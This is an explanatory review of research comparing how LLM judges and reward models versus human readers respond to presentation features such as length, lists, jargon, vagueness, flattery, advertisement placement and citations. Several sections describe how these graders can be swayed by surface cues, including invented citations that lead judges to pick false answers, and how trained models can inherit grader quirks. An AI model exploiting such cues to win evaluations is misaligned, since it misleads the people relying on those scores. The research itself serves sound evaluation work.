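# When machine readers and human readers prefer opposite presentations of the same content

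## What it means for two readers to prefer opposite presentations

Text written by language models is now often read both by a person, who has to decide whether to trust it, and by a machine reader, a second model that scores it, compares it with an alternative or learns from it. The two may respond differently to presentation, which is everything about an answer that can change while its claims stay the same, such as length, layout, wording, order and the display of sources. Researchers have started to measure how often their responses differ, and whether people dislike the version a model picks or check it badly.

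*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two ways a model might answer a question about the health benefits of exercise. It might answer, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight," or it might answer that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" through the regulation of blood pressure and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". Somebody wondering whether to take up running can use the plain version. The dense one suits a physiologist at best, and many physiologists would find it annoying. A model that grades answers can easily parse both.

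### The machine readers and the work they have taken over

A model judge is a language model prompted to score an output or to choose between two outputs. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual prompts. A scoring prompt sets a scale, such as 1 to 5 for the quality of a summary, and the judge returns a number. A pairwise comparison prompt shows two summaries of the same article, and the judge picks the better one or, if the prompt allows it, calls a tie. Pairwise comparison matters most here because people can do the same task and because, according to work the survey reviews, model and human verdicts agree more closely in it than in scoring.

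A reward model also gives answers a score, but it gets its standards from training on preferences instead of from a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard recipe. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers in which a person has already picked a winner. The recipe uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r:

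$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a one-half probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%. Training pushes the winner's score above the loser's until the probabilities fit the recorded choices. The calculation doesn't include people's reasons for choosing an answer. If the winners in the data tend to be longer, a model can fit the data better by rewarding length, even if nobody chose an answer for its length. Developers then train other models to get high scores, so a quirk of the grader can end up in those models' writing.

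People used to do much more of this reading. Gu and colleagues point out that expert assessment is expensive and hard to scale. The older automatic measures mostly count word overlap with a reference text and do poorly on open-ended writing. Researchers quickly turned to model judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 research papers on text generation and found that fewer than 1% used model judges before 2023. In 2025, 46% used them and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of that year's papers checked a model judge against people.

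Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found the same shift in research on long-form text in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. Half of the 284 papers they annotated by hand used model judges, and a growing share of this research uses people to check the judge. Often only a few people do the checking. Among papers that report the number of human annotators, the most common number is three. Both surveys cover academic papers, so they are only a rough guide to what companies do with their own products.

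### Liking a version and checking it well

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three claims: that models prefer the dense version of an answer, that people prefer the plain version, and that people are worse at finding errors in the dense version. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Saying that a model "prefers" a version means only that it picks that version.

Machine readers strongly prefer lists, but this preference seldom conflicts with that of human readers. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, but their choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of pairs, because people mostly preferred the structured version too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a similar but milder case, in which both people and model judges favour answers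 with diverse citations, but the model judges do so more strongly.

Liking a version also doesn't mean reading it well. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants worked solutions in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error. The most popular format, which states a plan and then carries it out, was the favourite of 26% of participants, against 22% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But participants located the error in only 57.1% of the flawed plan-based solutions, compared with 95.5% of the step-by-step ones. They also raised more false alarms on correct plan-based solutions than on correct step-by-step ones, 19.2% against 7.7%.

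The most popular format led by only two people, 13 to 11, which is too small a margin to show that people like whatever hides errors. Popularity was a poor guide to how well people could locate errors. One format that no participant chose as a favourite scored 73.2% at locating errors, higher than the most popular format.

How hard a text is for people to check doesn't predict whether a model will prefer it. A long unbroken paragraph may be hard to check and also score badly with a model judge that favours lists. The most dangerous case may be when both readers prefer the same version. If people check that version badly, the agreement will still look reassuring, and the important measure is how many errors both readers miss.

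Verification accuracy is how often a reader correctly says whether an output is right or wrong, so it measures how well people check, which a vote does not. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports 73.5% accuracy for ordinary step-by-step text and 85.6% for an interactive graph. This figure can mislead when most outputs are right. If 80 outputs in 100 are correct, a reader who accepts everything scores 80%. That is one reason to use a balanced measure of verifiability like the one in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026).

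*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for right and wrong model answers separately, and the difference is large. When the answer was right, the 24 participants judged it correctly an estimated 71% to 81% of the time, depending on its length. When it was wrong, they judged it correctly 54% of the time for medium-length answers, 31% for long ones and 25% for short ones. The effect of length is uncertain, because the study had only seven flawed answers across three length bands and the confidence intervals overlap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a short answer is easy to check because it is pleasant to read.

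### Preference rate and miscalibration

A rewrite pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature of presentation. Call the version with more of the feature the rewrite and the other one the original. For each pair *i* out of *N*, let *mᵢ* be 1 if the model picks the rewrite and 0 if it picks the original, and let *hᵢ* record the choice of the human majority in the same way. The preference rate of each reader is the share of pairs in which it picks the rewrite:

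$$P_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad P_{\text{human}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the two choices differ:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert m_i - h_i \rvert$$

Bharadwaj and colleagues use both quantities, under the names "skew" and "miscalibration rate".

A model and human readers have opposite preferences only if, on the same pairs, the model picks one kind of presentation more than half the time and people pick it less than half the time. If both rates are on the same side of one half, the difference is only a gap. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments, reward models and people had opposite preferences about length, since the models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time and people picked it 33.7% of the time. For jargon there was only a gap, because the models picked the version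 with more jargon 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%, both below one half.

How often each reader picks the rewrite does not determine how often the two disagree. Suppose a model picks the rewrite in eight pairs out of ten and people pick it in three. The model passes over the rewrite in only two pairs, so it must agree with people on at least one of the three rewrites they pick. They disagree on five pairs if the model also picks all three, and on nine if it picks only one of them.

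| Model picks the rewrite | People pick the rewrite | Both pick it | Pairs on which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

So the same two rates allow from five to nine disagreements. In the last two rows, both readers pick the rewrite five times, so their preference rates match, but they may agree on every item or on none.

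This happens in real data too. The two rates for jargon are about 27 points apart, so miscalibration could have been as low as about 27%, but Bharadwaj and colleagues measured more than 50%. The reward models therefore disagreed with people about jargon more often than a coin toss would, although the two preferences do not count as opposite.

Noise in the human majority also affects miscalibration. Three people voted on each pair, and for length the agreement rate was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. This means that about 14 of the 89 pairs had unanimous votes. A typical voter, scored against a majority that includes their own vote, would have a miscalibration of about 28%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe zero as the ideal, but no individual in their study would have come close to it on length.

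*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) argues that a judge's agreement with a pooled human label means little without a matched figure for how well people agree with that label. On its three benchmarks, the usual comparison often made judges appear to equal or beat people, but the matched comparison put people ahead overall. A miscalibration of 40% may be bad or unremarkable, depending on how a person would have scored.

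### Why researchers rewrite answers, and how rewriting goes wrong

Comparing ordinary answers doesn't easily show whether readers prefer length itself, because length, layout and quality tend to vary together. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. When headers were considered alone, a one-standard-deviation difference in their number was associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning. Once the analysis also included bold text, lists, emoji and code blocks, that figure fell to 9.1%. The figure for lists fell from 16.8% to 6.6%. Longer answers also won more often, but Zilinskas and colleagues note that they may be more complete.

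Rewriting breaks these links by changing one feature and holding the rest of the answer fixed. In practice, a language model does the rewriting, and it also changes things it wasn't asked to change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show this with a deliberately silly feature, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. A reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. When the rewriter changed the opening so that it no longer began with a vowel, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A naive reading would attribute the two-point difference to the vowel instead of the typos.

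They fix this by rewriting twice. The rewriter turns the new version back into one that starts with a vowel, and they then compare the two rewritten texts, both free of typos. In the example, both scored −5.6, so the apparent effect of the vowel disappeared. Bharadwaj and colleagues build their pairs this way.

The correction works if the rewriter makes the same accidental changes in both directions. This is plausible for typos but much less so for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add claims and shortening it removes them. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one specifies at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and says that people "may" see benefits that the short answer states outright. A reader who prefers one answer could be responding to the extra facts or the hedging as easily as to the length.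 Bharadwaj and colleagues' instruction for adding jargon also doesn't tell the rewriter to leave everything else unchanged. Reber and colleagues concede that judging whether a rewrite is good enough remains subjective.

### What each kind of study can show

Even a clean rewriting experiment shows only that a feature affects a reader's choice on the questions in the sample. It doesn't show whether the reader noticed a mistake or how often real answers differ in that feature.

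Votes on answers as models wrote them are closer to ordinary use, but the causes of a preference are still hard to separate. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with three model judges on 500 pairs of data-analysis reports. People chose the report with more pages 11.3 percentage points more often than the judges did on average. Because a report with more pages can contain more analysis, this gap may not be about length, even though it looks like the reverse of the length result above.

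Error-finding tests come closest to the job of a human reviewer. But researchers usually have to plant the errors, and a single planted error in an otherwise sound solution may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes models make on their own. The samples also tend to be small. Studies of reasoning traces (the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer) involve another kind of machine reader, a model that learns from the text or continues it. A trace can be useful to such a model even if no judge prefers it, so its usefulness has to be measured separately.

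None of these designs shows what happens once a grader's preferences become a training target. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which measures a reward model's sensitivity to a feature, does not reveal how a model trained on the reward model's scores will behave. Only a training experiment, in which researchers let the writer adapt and then examine what it writes, can show that. The finding would apply only to that writer and grader, and people would still have to read the results to judge whether the text became harder to check.

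## Rewriting experiments on length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features on both human and machine readers. For length, list-like structure and jargon, they used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. For sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, they generated 100 questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, they used 100 questions about research in language processing, reasoning that a vague answer to a scientific question is plainly worse.

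GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, wrote the answers and did all the rewriting. Three people then voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. Paid online participants in the United States and the United Kingdom voted on the pairs for four of the features. Judging vagueness required specialist knowledge, so the researchers cast those votes themselves.

The machine readers were four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, and three model judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied widely by feature.

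| Feature | Reward models pick it | People pick it | Pairs on which they differ | Agreement among voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | about 15% | 80.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 26–44% | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less than people | about 50% | about 41% | 74.1% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 77.3% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | below 50% | over 50% | 85.7% |

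Two of these entries follow from other figures. The range for length comes from the gap between the two preference rates and from the 39.4% average. The human rate for vagueness must be below 50%, because a correction that cut the models' rate from 61% to 38.5% brought it much closer to the human rate.

Noise among the voters can't explain the disagreement over jargon and vagueness. A typical voter differed from the majority on about 23% of jargon pairs and 14% of vagueness pairs, while the reward models differed on more than half. On length, a typical voter differed from the majority on 28% of pairs, and the reward models may not have differed much more often.

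The three model judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The judges also chose the flattering version of an answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models did not favor the flattering version more than people did.

### Lists and markdown

The preferences of machine and human readers are closest on structure, though the paper's appendix casts some doubt on this result. The double-rewrite method needs an instruction to remove the added structure, but the one printed in the appendix is to remove text that agrees with the user. This is probably a copying error, since it matches the sycophancy instruction word for word. If GPT-4o did receive it, the pairs didn't isolate structure.

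*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found much weaker human support for formatting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers with the same content in two forms, plain prose and markdown, the notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Five model judges saw every pair in both orders. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 1 means it chose markdown every time and 0 means it had no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o only 0.10.

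To find out whether human readers share this preference, Soumik and one volunteer each went through 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, four of the five judges chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, 17 to 40 points above the human average. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

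Thirty pairs can't establish much about human taste. Soumik puts the margin of error at 13 points either way, so the human rate could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because all 60 verdicts came from two people, one of whom designed the study. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, when chance alone would give about 50%. A third volunteer picked the first response all 30 times, and Soumik left those answers out. Two voters can't form a majority when they disagree, so the study has no proper figure for miscalibration. It does show that some judges pick markdown almost every time on pairs where two readers had no settled preference, but not that people dislike markdown.

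The judges may sometimes be right to favour markdown. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time. On creative writing, Claude Sonnet 4 had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. There were only ten questions per topic, but the pattern makes sense because headings and code blocks help a technical answer more than a story. Soumik concedes that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in readability on technical questions, but still calls their overall preference for markdown a bias.

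The 57% is far below the roughly 90% of pairs on which Bharadwaj and colleagues' voters chose the more structured version. Majority voting accounts for some of the difference. If each voter independently picks the structured version 75% of the time, a majority of three picks it 84% of the time. But the same calculation raises 57% only to 60%. A more likely explanation is that the texts differed. An instruction to make an answer "more structured" lets the rewriter reorganise the material, which may help a reader more than adding bullet points.

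*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint, looks for features in cases where people and model judges disagreed, rather than starting from a list of suspected ones. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the researchers, from Microsoft and Yonsei University, drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between human and model verdicts in five public datasets. An automatic procedure picked out interpretable features that might account for the mismatches.

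The researchers then measured the strength of each feature on a separate set of cases, those where the judge and people had agreed. They altered the feature and counted how often the judge changed its decision. Recasting answers as comprehensive lists had the largest effect, with a mean reversal rate of 28.6%. The rates for the other features were 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. For GPT-4o, the rate for lists was 39.4%. (It is a coincidence that this equals Bharadwaj and colleagues' overall disagreement rate.)

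GPT-4o barely favoured markdown in Soumik's test, so a 39.4% reversal rate is surprising. A "comprehensive" list may well contain more than the answer it replaces, and the judge may be responding to the extra content. The rates also measure only changes in the models' decisions. People might have changed their minds too if they had seen the new list, since readers often like lists. A reversal therefore shows that a change of format can overturn a judge's verdict, but a second human vote is needed to show that people would reject the new one.

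### Length

Reward models preferred the longer version and people preferred the shorter one, but with only about 90 usable pairs, chance alone could move either preference rate by around ten points. With that margin, the rate at which people chose the longer version would still be well below half, while the reward models' rate could be as low as 50%. The evidence is therefore stronger for people's preference than for the reward models'.

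Model judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. In 16 cases the "expanded" version was shorter, so scores were based on actual length. On the same scale as before, but with positive scores now meaning a preference for the longer version, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12.

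A second test paired 25 full answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the full answer at least 88% of the time. This result alone doesn't show whether the judges favor completeness or length, because either preference would lead them to choose the longer text. Across the two tests, however, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o chose the longer text when it had more content but showed no preference for it when the extra length was padding.

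Length can affect GPT-4o's verdicts despite its near-neutral score. EconoTimes reports that in *Auditing the Judge* a change of length reversed GPT-4o's verdict in 36.6% of held-out cases. A judge can favour the long version on some questions and the short version on others, and these preferences will cancel out in an average.

The direction of length bias may also depend on the task. Fronset, a company that publishes a commercial benchmark, reports in *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* that in 17 of 22 tasks, the answers its judges picked were shorter than the ones they rejected. This is weak evidence, since nobody rewrote the answers and the shorter ones may have been better, but it is another reason not to assume that a model judge rewards length.

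### Jargon and vagueness

People and reward models disagree about jargon mostly because people dislike it and the models don't penalize it. People rejected jargon in about four pairs out of five, while the reward models were close to indifferent. Jargon had one of the smallest reversal rates in *Auditing the Judge*.

The reward models also didn't choose jargon more often when people preferred it. People chose the jargon version in about a fifth of the pairs. The two preference rates and the miscalibration of more than 50% imply that the reward models chose jargon in fewer than 44% of those pairs and in more than 48% of the others. Only about 19 pairs had a human majority for jargon, so the difference between 44% and 48% isn't meaningful. But a model that could distinguish technical questions from casual ones should have chosen jargon clearly more often in the pairs where people preferred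 it.

These pairs probably exaggerate how much people dislike technical language in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues told the rewriter to use "advanced jargon" for a technically proficient audience, but the voters were members of the public. A specialist reading an answer in their own field might vote differently.

The paper illustrates vagueness with two answers to a question about how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer describes a shift to transformer models, names two families of them, and explains how researchers fine-tune such systems on ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer lists headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications" with almost no content under each. Most human readers chose the specific answer, but the reward model chose the vague one. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training data may penalise vague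 statements less because they are harder to prove false. If so, a machine reader can learn to favour text that contains little a human could check.

But the reward models may be choosing the vague answer for its layout or breadth rather than its vagueness. The vague answer in the example is laid out like a list, and these models choose the more structured version nearly nine times in ten. The rewriting instructions also ask for a wide range of aspects in the vague version and greater depth on a single aspect in the specific one. The human votes also have a weakness, because the voters had designed the experiment and regarded a preference for vague answers as a flaw.

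### Where the preferences come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork data to find where the reward models' preferences came from. When one answer was a list and the other wasn't, the list had won 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn a preference from imbalances like these.

They also calculated the correlation between each feature and each reader's choices on the rewrite pairs. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is positive if a reader tends to pick the answer with more of the feature and negative if the reader tends to avoid it. Across the five features, it averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but the difference in sign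 matters more, because it shows that people lean slightly against these features while the models lean moderately towards them.

They conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data. This fits the results for structure, where 65.5% in the training data became 89.5% in the models' choices. It doesn't fit the results for jargon, where the models' rate of 47.5% is a little lower than the 54.4% in the training data but more than twice the 20.9% from people reading the rewrite pairs. In ordinary data, technical words often come with technical questions and knowledgeable answers, so an annotator who wants expertise will often pick the answer with jargon. The reward model is trained on that choice without the reason for it. When a rewrite changes the jargon but not the expertise, people usually choose the version with less jargon, while the model still chooses the one with more about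 half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the change in the human votes differently. They suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it is the only difference between two answers, so voters may react to it more strongly than they would in ordinary reading. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't separate them. The analysis also covers only the reward models. The three model judges come from companies that don't train on a shared public dataset, so the origin of their preferences can only be inferred.

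In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models acting as judges. Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text. Each type of surface cue shifted them in its own characteristic direction. Adding that direction to the activations for an unaltered answer changed the score much as the cue would, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer containing the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

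This shows how a cue can influence the verdict, but it explains little about length or jargon. Xu and colleagues ran the intervention on three cues that lower scores, including a note saying that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful. The cues closest to ordinary presentation hardly raised scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the judge they studied most closely, a little padding added about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale and a few scholarly terms added 0.17, compared with 0.78 for a sentence saying that someone had carefully revised the answer.

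Such small effects don't contradict the strong preferences in the paired experiments, because a slight advantage can decide every comparison between two otherwise equal answers.

### Attempts to correct the judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to undo the reward models' preferences with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They kept the original winner to teach the models that adding the feature doesn't make a worse answer better than its rival. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples.

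Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement came mainly from jargon, where disagreement fell by about 17 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 31), and vagueness, where it fell by about 23 (9 to 36). These intervals are wide because each feature had only 100 pairs. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, but chance could explain those increases.

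The results for length show the method's limits. The corrected models picked the longer answer 15 points less often, which brought their rate much closer to the human one. But their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, with an interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. The models had learned to choose long answers less often without clearly learning which long answers people reject, as one would expect from counterexamples in which the longer answer is always the rejected one. GPT-4o also wrote both the counterexamples and the test pairs using the same rewriting instructions, so the models may partly have learned to recognise its rewriting style.

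The correction in *Auditing the Judge* adjusts the judge's verdicts without changing the judge itself. A regression estimates how strongly each feature influences the judge's decision, and the method then removes that effect. This takes little compute and works even when only the judge's owner can retrain it. EconoTimes reports that the method removes about 31.8% of the shifts caused by the features, so roughly two thirds remain. Because the adjustment relies on average effects, it will also tend to penalise a helpful list along with a pointless one.

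Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight other ways of running a judge, including showing the answers in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdict changes, taking a majority of repeated verdicts, supplying a scoring rubric, and asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. Combining the two orders, the rubric and the reasoning worked best on ordinary data. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a collection of model answers with human votes, this combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. No method produced a statistically significant gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

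The improvement in agreement didn't come from weakening the judges' preferences about presentation. Under the combined method, Claude Sonnet 4's markdown score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the markdown score to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No method reduced the preference for length in every judge. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a method has removed these preferences.

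The best method also depends on the material. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where the worse answer has some superficial appeal, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. Showing both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts disagreed lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because it discarded correct verdicts. For markdown, Soumik recommends either telling the judge to ignore formatting or putting both answers into the same format before judging, which doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction.

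### Newer judges and the placement of an advertisement

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how eight newer judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, respond to the position of an advertisement in a model's answer. They took 258 conversations, kept the answer and the advertising message fixed, and put the advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They labelled the advertisement as sponsored in one condition and left it unlabelled in the other. People and judges compared the versions two at a time and could call a tie.

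The researchers used these comparisons to calculate a score for each position, with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 means no preference. Without a label, people liked the late position best (0.352), followed by the end (0.281). With a label, they preferred the end (0.364) to the late position (0.252). In both conditions, they disliked having the advertisement first.

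Every judge ranked the end position highest, with or without a label on the advertisement, except Mistral Large 3 when there was no label. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the end 0.688 without a label and 0.846 with one. Leaving ties aside, the unlabelled scores imply that people would choose the late position over the end about 56% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 would choose the end over the late position at least 69% of the time. People and judges from 2026 therefore had opposite preferences, although the human preference was mild.

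When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two versions in the same study, the judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of comparisons on average, and even the most consistent judge did so in 24%. A reversal rate of 8%, like the one for jargon in *Auditing the Judge*, is therefore informative only if the order and everything else about the test stay the same.

Models can learn these human preferences. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly predicted 36.5% of the human verdicts on unlabelled advertisements before training and 55.8% after training on people's votes. The best of the eight larger judges reached 50.3%. Each comparison had only one human verdict per question, so some of the remaining errors must come from differences between individual readers.

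### Which features divide the two readers

Most of this evidence comes from older judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025, and the most detailed figures from *Auditing the Judge* concern GPT-4o. Newer versions may still be biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested a later Skywork reward model and found it still highly susceptible to several of 12 biases. But the results for length, lists, jargon and vagueness may not hold for the judges of late 2026, especially since judges from the same period already differed so much. Ai and colleagues tested judges released in 2026, but only on advertisements, and three of their eight judges date from 2025.

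With that caution, the two preference rates sort the features as follows.

| Relation | Feature and machine reader | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite preferences | Length, reward models | The models' rate is barely above half |
| Opposite preferences | Vagueness, reward models | The researchers were the human voters, and the vague version may look more like a list |
| Opposite preferences | Unlabelled advertisement, late or at the end, seven of the eight newer judges | People's preference is mild |
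| Gap | Jargon, reward models | The voters were not specialists |
| Gap | Sycophancy, model judges | People were evenly split |
| Gap | Markdown, four of five model judges | There were two human readers |
| Gap | Labelled advertisement, Claude Opus 4.6 | Both readers prefer the end |
| Agreement | List-like structure, reward models | The printed rewriting instruction is wrong |

The reward models' results on sycophancy don't fit any of these groups. The models preferred the sycophantic version about as often as humans did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs. The model judges' results on length don't fit either, because some judges preferred the longer version, one preferred the shorter, and GPT-4o had almost no overall preference.

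## Rewriting experiments on citations, confident wording and apparent complexity

Citations, a confident tone and elaborate detail suggest that somebody has checked an answer, or at least that somebody could. Unlike length or jargon, they give readers a direct reason to trust it. But a language model can easily add any of them, and they help readers check the answer only if the citations are real, the confidence is justified and the detail is accurate.

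A model judge usually sees only the question and the answers, so it can't open a citation to check it as a person can. It may reward citations anyway. In ordinary writing, answers that name their sources are probably right more often than answers that don't, so a model can learn from its training data to favour citations, much as it can learn to favour length. Some prompts also ask for this. The one in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* tells judges to assess the "appropriate use of citations", although they can't open any of them. Rewarding citations without checking them works tolerably well while writers cite honestly, but fails when a writer adds them for show.

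### Citations that add no facts

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built 400 pairs of answers to measure the effect of citations. Half the questions come from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and half from FinQA, which requires arithmetic on financial reports. The plain answer in each pair gives its evidence, its reasoning and a conclusion. The cited answer adds a block that repeats the evidence with source titles and citation markers. One question is whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both versions say yes and give the evidence that both men were American.

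Zhao and colleagues count a tie as the right verdict because the cited version contains no new facts. When the prompt asked only which answer was better overall, the judges gave these verdicts on the HotpotQA pairs.

| Judge | Chose the cited version | Called a tie | Chose the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 48.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47.2% | 52.5% | 0.3% |

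Claude and DeepSeek, whose figures were near one half, called a tie on nearly all the other pairs and almost never chose the plain version, so they weren't guessing. Results on FinQA were similar. On 1,000 pairs with more natural differences in citation, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version even more often, 93.5% of the time, while Claude and DeepSeek chose it less than 25% of the time.

Length doesn't explain the preference for the cited version, although that version is longer. When Zhao and colleagues added padding without citations, the judges chose the unpadded answer at least 92% of the time. When they repeated the evidence without naming its source, GPT-5.5 never chose the longer version and rejected it outright in 83.8% of comparisons. With the source labels and citation formatting restored, it chose the longer version 74.5% of the time. Source labels alone won 58.8% of comparisons with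 GPT-5.5, but only 28.2% with Claude and 9.5% with DeepSeek.

These choices may not all be mistakes. A real source title helps a reader look something up, and Zhao and colleagues accept that a judge should sometimes assess traceability. But the preference can distort a comparison between systems. When they compared two systems that differed only in the citation block, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations in 371 of 400 comparisons, and the other 29 were ties.

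People didn't judge these constructed pairs. Two graduate students checked 200 of the less artificial pairs for correctness, and both called the answers equivalent in 183 cases, but this doesn't show which version they would have preferred.

The closest human comparison comes from 100 other pairs, in which the cited answer was slightly vaguer than the plain one. GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of comparisons, while at least one of the two human annotators called a tie on 96 of the pairs. Their different instructions may explain some of the apparent difference. GPT-5.5 was asked only to pick the better answer, but the annotators also had to say whether the citations added anything of substance. People who weren't asked this might also have favoured the cited answers.

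### Citations on a wrong answer

A judge does limited harm by preferring one of two equally good answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations can make a judge choose a false answer. They used TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions, and had a model add invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer only. As judges, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%.

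Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same pairs without the citations, so some of these errors could come from gaps in the judges' knowledge. A second test on TruthfulQA makes that unlikely to be the main cause. The same three judges were correct 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time when the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one tentative. They could apparently identify most of the right answers, and the invented citations misled them far more than the confident tone did.

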